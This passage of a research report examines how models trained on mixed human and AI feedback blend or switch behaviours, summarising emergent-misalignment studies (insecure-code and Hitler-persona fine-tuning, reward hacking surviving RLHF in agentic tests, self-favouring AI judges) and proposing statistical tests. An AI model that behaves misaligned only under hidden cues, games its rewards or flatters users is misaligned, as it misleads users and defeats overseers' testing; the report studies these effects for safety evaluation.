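In the second experiment, the bad examples were answers to programming tasks that contained security flaws and gave no warning about them. Dubiński and colleagues mixed these with harmless answers to ordinary requests. They asked each model the eight general questions twice, once unchanged and once with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

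| Insecure code in the data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have found almost nothing wrong with GPT-4o, even when nine-tenths of its fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of ordinary prompts. A small amount of ordinary chat apparently teaches the model in which contexts to avoid the bad behaviour.

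Raising the share of insecure code from 20 to 90 per cent barely changed GPT-4o's behaviour under the coding-style prompt. This fits the earlier argument about shares within a context. The rest of the data was chat, a different kind of request, so all the coding examples were insecure in both mixtures. The misalignment rate stayed well below 100 per cent because the test questions resembled programming tasks only in format.

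The averages also hide large differences between questions. Under the coding-style prompt, some questions drew more misaligned answers at a middling share of insecure code than at a high one, and others drew almost none until the share passed a threshold. In one question with a peak in the middle, the user offers to grant the model a single wish. The researchers trained six GPT-4o models at each of three shares, 20, 50 and 90 per cent, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They can't fully explain the cause. A developer who tests two mixtures can't assume that a mixture between them will produce an intermediate rate of misaligned answers.

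The general pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, with insecure code and bad security advice. For the bad advice, the cue was a request to explain something as if to a complete beginner, which many users would write without thinking about how the model was trained.

### Good examples after bad ones

A developer who finds a problem after fine-tuning may try to fix it with another round. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chat examples. The more chat examples they used, the less misaligned the models became. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but 0.41 per cent of its answers under the coding-style prompt were still misaligned.

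The paper describes this rate as ten times higher than the one on ordinary prompts. But 0.41 per cent of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs) is about ten bad answers, all from two of the questions, against roughly one without the coding prompt. Later chat training had removed most of the conditional behaviour, and these few answers are only weak evidence that some of it remained in this model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment under the coding-style prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 chat examples. The pattern also held in a related GPT-4o experiment that used chat data from another source.

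Mixing the chat data into training left more than 20 per cent misalignment under the coding-style prompt, while training on it last left far less. This suggests that the last stage has more influence, but the amount of chat data may explain part of the difference.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that much more misalignment remained. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its models had first learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, and this made them misaligned more broadly. Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task with tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

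This case comes closest to a conflict between two kinds of feedback, because automated scoring rewarded one behaviour and preference training later rewarded another. The model adopted the later behaviour on the kind of prompt that preference training covered. If a developer trains on AI feedback about coding tasks and then on human feedback about conversations, the model could likewise keep to the AI judge's standard on coding tasks and to human preferences in conversation. The human feedback probably has to include coding tasks to change the model's behaviour on them.

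### Marking the bad examples

If a model will look for cues anyway, a developer might supply one by adding a note to every prompt from a given source. Researchers have tried something similar, called inoculation prompting, with examples of bad behaviour. They add a system prompt during training that makes the behaviour seem expected, then leave it out when people use the model.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. A model trained without a note in its prompts gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question had the same unusual format as those 90 examples. When the training prompts included the note "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten training runs produced models that almost never gave that name unless the question also included the note, in which case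 they gave it nearly 100 per cent of the time.

Other prompts also set off the behaviour. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered it at substantial rates. The results varied widely between training runs, and a second note with different wording had an effect much closer to the intended one. A marker such as "answer written by a person" might therefore separate two sources well in testing, but the model could still produce the marked behaviour when a user happens to write something similar.

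The effect can also depend on who wrote the examples. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when a note told it to, then asked it general questions under the same note. It gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on answers by Qwen3-32B. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't make misaligned answers less common. The experiment included no human examples, but these might produce a stronger link to the cue, because people's answers usually differ more from what a model would write than another model's do.

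### What mixing leaves in the activations

Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text, and these changes can reveal what the model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The average difference over the first few tokens of unrelated web text indicated the subject. When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. An AI agent given these results identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only question the models.

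Mixing in other data makes these traces harder to detect. The researchers taught three small models false facts with 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding just one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces dropped to the level of an untrained model, though the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of the false facts. Faint traces therefore don't prove that a model has lost a behaviour.

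Some signals can be detected even when only a small share of the training examples carry them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that grew stronger when as little as 5 per cent of the training data consisted of incorrect answers. The researchers already knew that this feature was linked to misalignment. To use the same approach on human and AI examples, a developer would first have to find a feature that tracks the point on which they disagree.

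### When one source helps and the other hurts

Two sets of examples can interfere with each other even if they don't contradict each other, and the effect may run mainly in one direction. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) had GPT-5-mini turn neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise. They fine-tuned models on many combinations of these types, always with 6,000 examples split equally among the types, and tested each model on types it had not trained on.

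Training Qwen3-32B on definitions in place of an average type of exercise raised its accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 percentage points. Training it on those questions in place of an average type lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The effects clearly differed by direction in 14 of the 28 pairs of types, and in three pairs one type helped the other but the other hurt it. A similarity measure can't show this difference because it gives the same value in both directions.

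A single type could also undo the benefit of the rest. Exercises in criticising a study's methods lowered accuracy on the multi-fact questions by 9.7 points. When Siboni and Rostami left these critiques and two other types out of an equal mix of types, accuracy rose from 22 to 34 per cent. It was 20 per cent with no fine-tuning.

The study's exercises did not give opposing answers to the same question, so its results are little help in predicting which of two conflicting behaviours a model would learn. They do suggest that adding AI examples can make a model worse at the tasks people wrote examples for, even when the AI answers don't contradict the human ones. Such a drop therefore does not prove that the sources conflict. Training on each source alone and on both together, with the same total number of examples, would show which source's tasks the model does worse on when the two are combined.

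### From bad examples to human and AI ones

The argument about loss applies to any two sets of answers, good or bad. Alice and Bob differed only in when they refused, and the model still kept their answers separate. The first reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained also kept preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness separate. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model trained on human and AI feedback to behave differently depending on context when the prompt reveals the source.

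The spread to unrelated topics is harder to extrapolate. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may start acting like a malicious character in general, because text from its original training links the two. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the strength of such links affects how well inoculation works. A preference for longer answers or a more formal tone is probably less strongly linked to a general character, so the effects of a conflict over style might stay closer to the training prompts.

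The cues in these experiments were also unusually reliable, since every poisonous recipe was for fish and no safe one was. Human and AI datasets tend to overlap. A developer can measure the overlap by training a simple classifier to guess the source from the prompt alone. If each source wrote half of the answers and the classifier is right only half of the time, it has found no cue, and an output mixture is more likely. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the model could learn to switch. Having both sources answer the same prompts removes the cue, but the model will then give some users one source's answer and some the other's, unless the developer chooses which answer to keep.

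## Testing whether a trained model blends, switches or contradicts itself

A developer can find out what a model learned from conflicting human and AI feedback by comparing it with two models, each trained on only one source. The developer needs many answers to each prompt, because a model that compromises in every answer can have the same average score as one that follows the human feedback half the time and the AI feedback the other half.

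The procedure has five steps:

1. Train one comparison model on the human feedback alone and another on the AI feedback alone.
2. Find prompts on which the two comparison models behave differently.
3. Collect many answers to each prompt from the comparison models, the mixed model and the reference model, at the temperature that users will get.
4. Do the same with paraphrases of each prompt, and with cues typical of each source's data.
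5. Repeat the training at several mixing fractions, with several random seeds at each.

Dubiński and colleagues came close to this design in their insecure-code experiments. They used mixtures from 0 to 100 per cent and repeated the training several times at each, but they did not compare human with AI feedback.

### Comparison models and prompts

The comparison models should start from the same reference model and train on the same number of examples with the same settings. If people and the judge labelled the same pairs, the two models then differ only in their training labels. If people and the judge labelled different prompts, the models may behave differently simply because one was trained on more homework questions.

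In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of bad answers. For 12 of these, they also trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and seed. They measured each rise in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest rise possible. Across four behaviours, including sycophancy and deception, the average shift was 0.26 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.02 for the controls. The matched controls therefore show that the change came from the content of the answers, not from fine-tuning on those prompts.

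Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, even on the hallucination and sycophancy that two of the datasets taught directly. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method, which left much of this model's network untouched, had little effect on it. A mixed model that shows no trace of the AI feedback might also have failed to learn from it for technical reasons. If the AI-only model shows no trace either, a technical failure is the likelier explanation.

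In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that models respond to differently. They sampled 150,000 pairs of values from more than 3,000 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. In other versions of the requests, the user leans towards one of the values.

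Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated step matched the models' answers to the scale. The researchers used this method because asking a model directly for a number gave unreliable scores. They kept requests on which the models' scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5. For two comparison models, that would mean a gap of at least three points.

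Disagreement between models can also come from the rules they were trained to follow. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. All five failed to comply on 0.7 per cent of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. Some rules conflicted, such as one to assume good intentions and others to avoid harm. If an AI judge applied written principles, the developer should look for contradictions in those principles before blaming the mix of human and AI feedback.

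Some prompts will show large gaps only by chance, so the developer should choose the prompts with the biggest gaps using one batch of answers and calculate the results from a fresh batch. A random sample of ordinary prompts is also useful for estimating how often users would encounter the conflict.

### The blend coefficient

The blend coefficient measures how far the mixed model's average score has moved from the AI-only model's towards the human-only model's:

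B = (S_mixed − S_AI) / (S_human − S_AI)

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it corrects a user's mistake and 0 if it agrees with it. The AI-only model averages 0.8, the human-only model 0.2 and the mixed model 0.5. B is then (0.5 − 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.5. A value near 0 or 1 suggests that one source dominates. B can also fall outside that range. If the mixed model averaged 0.9, B would be −0.17, and the mixed model would correct users more often than either of the other two.

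B is uninformative when the comparison models behave similarly. In this example, if each average has a standard error of 0.03, B's standard error is about 0.06. It would be about 0.37 if the comparison models were only 0.1 apart.

To check for cancellation, the developer should also compare the mixed model with the reference model prompt by prompt. If the labels cancelled out, both models should correct users on the same prompts and about equally often.

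The mixing fractions should be closest together around the predicted cancellation point. In the earlier Great Wall calculation with β = 0.1, human shares of 30, 40 and 50 per cent give blend coefficients of about 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. A developer who tested only 0, 50 and 100 per cent would miss most of this switch and might conclude that the model nearly always follows people's labels.

### Three models that average 0.5

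Three mixed models that each average 0.5 on correcting a user's mistake have the same blend coefficient, even if they behave differently. A *mixing* model corrects the user in half of its answers to every prompt. A *switching* model always corrects the user on half of the prompts and never on the rest. A *hedging* model half-corrects the user in every answer, scoring 0.5 each time.

The variance of the scores tells them apart. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into two parts:

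total variance = variance of the prompts' average scores + average variance within a prompt

| Model | Within prompts | Between prompts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0.25 | 0 | Output mixture |
| Switching | 0 | 0.25 | Context-dependent |
| Hedging | 0 | 0 | Intermediate |

The figure is 0.25 because every score of 0 or 1 is 0.5 from the average, and 0.5² is 0.25. Real models usually show some variance within prompts and some between them. For example, a model that corrects users in 80 per cent of its answers to half of the prompts and 20 per cent of its answers to the rest has a variance of 0.16 within prompts and 0.09 between them.

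With only one answer per prompt, the mixing and switching models look the same. Even with ten answers per prompt, chance makes the mixing model's variance between prompts look like 0.025 instead of zero. To correct for this, the tester can estimate the variance within prompts, divide it by the number of answers per prompt, and subtract the result from the observed variance between prompts.

The split also shows how to make the average more precise. With 100 randomly chosen prompts and ten answers to each, the average has a standard error of about 0.016 for the mixing model and 0.05 for the switching model. Sampling more answers per prompt would reduce the error for the mixing model but not for the switching model, where only adding prompts would reduce it.

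Variance between prompts doesn't prove that the model switches between sources, because a model trained on one source may also correct obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones. The case for switching is stronger if the mixed model varies more than both comparison models and if its variation follows a feature that distinguishes the human data from the AI data.

The grader must allow scores between 0 and 1 to recognise the hedging model. A yes-or-no grader would score each hedge as 0 or 1, which could make the model look like a mixing one. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar loss of detail in a check for compliance with the rules. The check passed every OpenAI model when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All of them refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives.

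Middle scores can also hide contradictions. An answer that says accounts differ might score 0.5, but so might one that confirms the claim in its first sentence and denies it in its last, so the grader should record self-contradiction separately.

### Paraphrases and cues

Suppose a model always corrects formal questions and never corrects casual ones. If a tester writes every question in both styles and pools the answers, each question's answers average 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, the same as for the mixing model. Calculating the variance separately for each wording reveals the switch, because the variance within each wording is zero. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits variance in this way into questions, wordings and repeated runs, but it draws only one answer per wording, so it can't separate variance between wordings from variance between runs.

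Paraphrases show whether a result depends on incidental wording, so they should change as little else as possible. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content and answer format. Cues deliberately change a feature that differs between the two sources' data, such as tone or layout. They are essential because a model can look almost faultless until a prompt resembles part of its training data, as the coding-style prompts showed.

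*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that many studies don't check whether their paraphrases preserve meaning, so a changed answer may reflect a changed question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests whether models attend to a living subject before an object, is more careful. One language model rewrote 285 prompts and two others checked the results. The researchers also read 50 of the paraphrases and found no changes in meaning. None of four models showed a statistically reliable shift in behaviour on 262 matched prompts.

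Wording mattered much more in *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are. It compared a standard prompt with five rewordings, drawing ten answers to each from every model. One model's score averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and as much as 7.97 with a rewording. The rank correlation between models' scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. Choosing between two stated actions may be less sensitive to wording than open-ended writing, so a developer can't assume that a result from one kind of task holds for another.

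### Following behaviour through training

Finding out which training stage produced a model's behaviour requires testing it during training, not only at the end. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, and sampled five answers to each at temperature 0.7. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched the researchers' judgement in 92 of 100 checked cases.

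Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. After Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After it trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, neutral answers rose by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. In both cases the model moved towards the most common stance in its training data, which was neutral in 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples and supportive in 67 per cent of those in Alpaca.

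Preference training on two standard datasets usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. In these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in style.

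The researchers then created pairs of answers with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. When they trained Llama-3-3B to prefer the supportive answers, its support on immigration questions rose by 53 points with DPO, by 15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. When they trained it to prefer the opposing answers, DPO moved it only partway toward opposition.

These experiments varied the values in the data but not the source of the labels (people or an AI judge). They still give a developer reason to test the comparison models before and after preference training. If the answers in each pair rarely differ on the disputed point, the human-only and AI-only models may behave alike even though people and the judge disagree.

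Bhatia and colleagues also found that a lower β reduced the change under DPO, whereas the formula for the ideal policy predicts a larger change. A lower β also weakens each DPO update, so training may have stopped well short of the ideal policy. Developers should therefore check the formula's predictions against trained models.

The stance measure would show a hedging model as neutral, but it could not distinguish a mixing model from a switching one because it averages over answers and questions.

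### Graders that share the AI source's bias

An AI grader may have the same preferences as the AI judge that labelled the training data. If the grader adds 0.1 to every model's average score, B stays the same, because B depends only on differences. But a bias towards one kind of answer can distort B. Suppose the hedging model's answers should average 0.5, but the grader overrates polite hedges and gives them 0.8. With the comparison models still at 0.2 and 0.8, B falls from 0.5 to 0, and the model seems to have learned only from the AI judge.

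*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken this bias. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 8 per cent, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) allows for this by asking three models from other families which of two summaries is better. It counts a judge's choice of its own summary as illegitimate only when those models prefer the other summary.

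Using a grader from another company may not solve the problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines data on language models' preference for model-written text and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If models share a preference for model-written text, a different grader will probably have it too. Rewording the grader's instructions is not a reliable fix either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined prompt features such as length and sentence form and found none that consistently raised agreement between judge models.

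Domingues and colleagues used one grader from Meta and one from OpenAI, which agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.80) but less well with a human annotator (0.59 and 0.60). The human-labelled sample contained extra difficult cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but agreement between AI graders doesn't guarantee agreement with people. AI graders can also disagree with each other. When Zhang and colleagues had three models check answers against the Model Spec, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent as problematic and the other two about 36 per cent each (kappa 0.42 among the three).

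The developer should have people grade a random sample of answers from every model, without knowing which model wrote each one, and calculate B from their scores as well. The graders should judge only whether an answer corrects the mistake. If they graded how much they liked it, their scores would reflect the same human preferences that the test is supposed to measure.

### Temperature, averages and training runs

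Sampling at temperature 0 can hide an output mixture. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses this setting to measure how consistently a model answers paraphrases of a question. The setting isolates the effect of wording, but a model that corrects users 45 per cent of the time in ordinary use could accept the user's mistake in every paraphrase and appear perfectly consistent.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models given the same prompt repeatedly flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. Judging a prompt from one answer gave the wrong classification 7.6 per cent of the time, and the paper recommends at least ten answers. Ten are enough to detect an even mixture, because all ten would agree only about once in 500 tests. But if a behaviour appears in only a tenth of answers, there is a 35 per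 cent chance that ten answers would miss it, compared with 4 per cent for 30 answers.

An average over different behaviours can be just as misleading. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on eight standard questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Two mixed models could likewise have the same blend coefficient even if one follows people on tone and the judge on facts and the other does the reverse. The developer should therefore calculate B separately for each disputed behaviour.

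Training runs on the same data can also produce different models. If half the runs produced a model that always corrects users and half produced one that never does, the average would again be 0.5, even though each model shows dominance. Three runs would all turn out the same way a quarter of the time, and six runs only about 3 per cent of the time. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their margins of error don't include this variation.

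Even when runs differ less, three are often too few. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of three runs has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.25. With six runs the margin is about 0.10, and with ten it is about 0.07.

Comparing models on the same prompts makes each run more informative. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. If a tester draws one answer per problem and treats the two models' scores as independent, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Neither step reduces the variation between training runs.

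### When to call a behaviour stable

Before testing, the developer should decide how large a change would matter, for example 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. It is reasonable to call the mixed model's behaviour stable if all of the following hold:

- The comparison models clearly differ on the disputed behaviour, and human graders confirm the difference.
- For every paraphrase and cue, the 95 per cent interval for the change in score lies within 0.1 of zero.
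- At least six training runs show the same pattern of variance within and between prompts, with average scores that differ by less than 0.1.
- Small changes in the mixing fraction don't move the score by more than 0.1.

A statistically insignificant change in score doesn't show that a paraphrase has little effect. If the score changes by 0.02 with an interval from −0.15 to 0.19, the effect could still be large, whereas an interval from −0.03 to 0.07 would rule out a large effect.

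An output mixture can pass this test if it gives each answer at a steady rate, even though users can't predict which one they will get. Context-dependent behaviour fails the second condition by definition. A developer can still call the switch stable if the same cue moves the score by a similar amount in every run, but only for the cues they tested.

A model needs retesting after any later training stage, because more training can make one side of an even mixture dominate, as it did with Alice and Bob.
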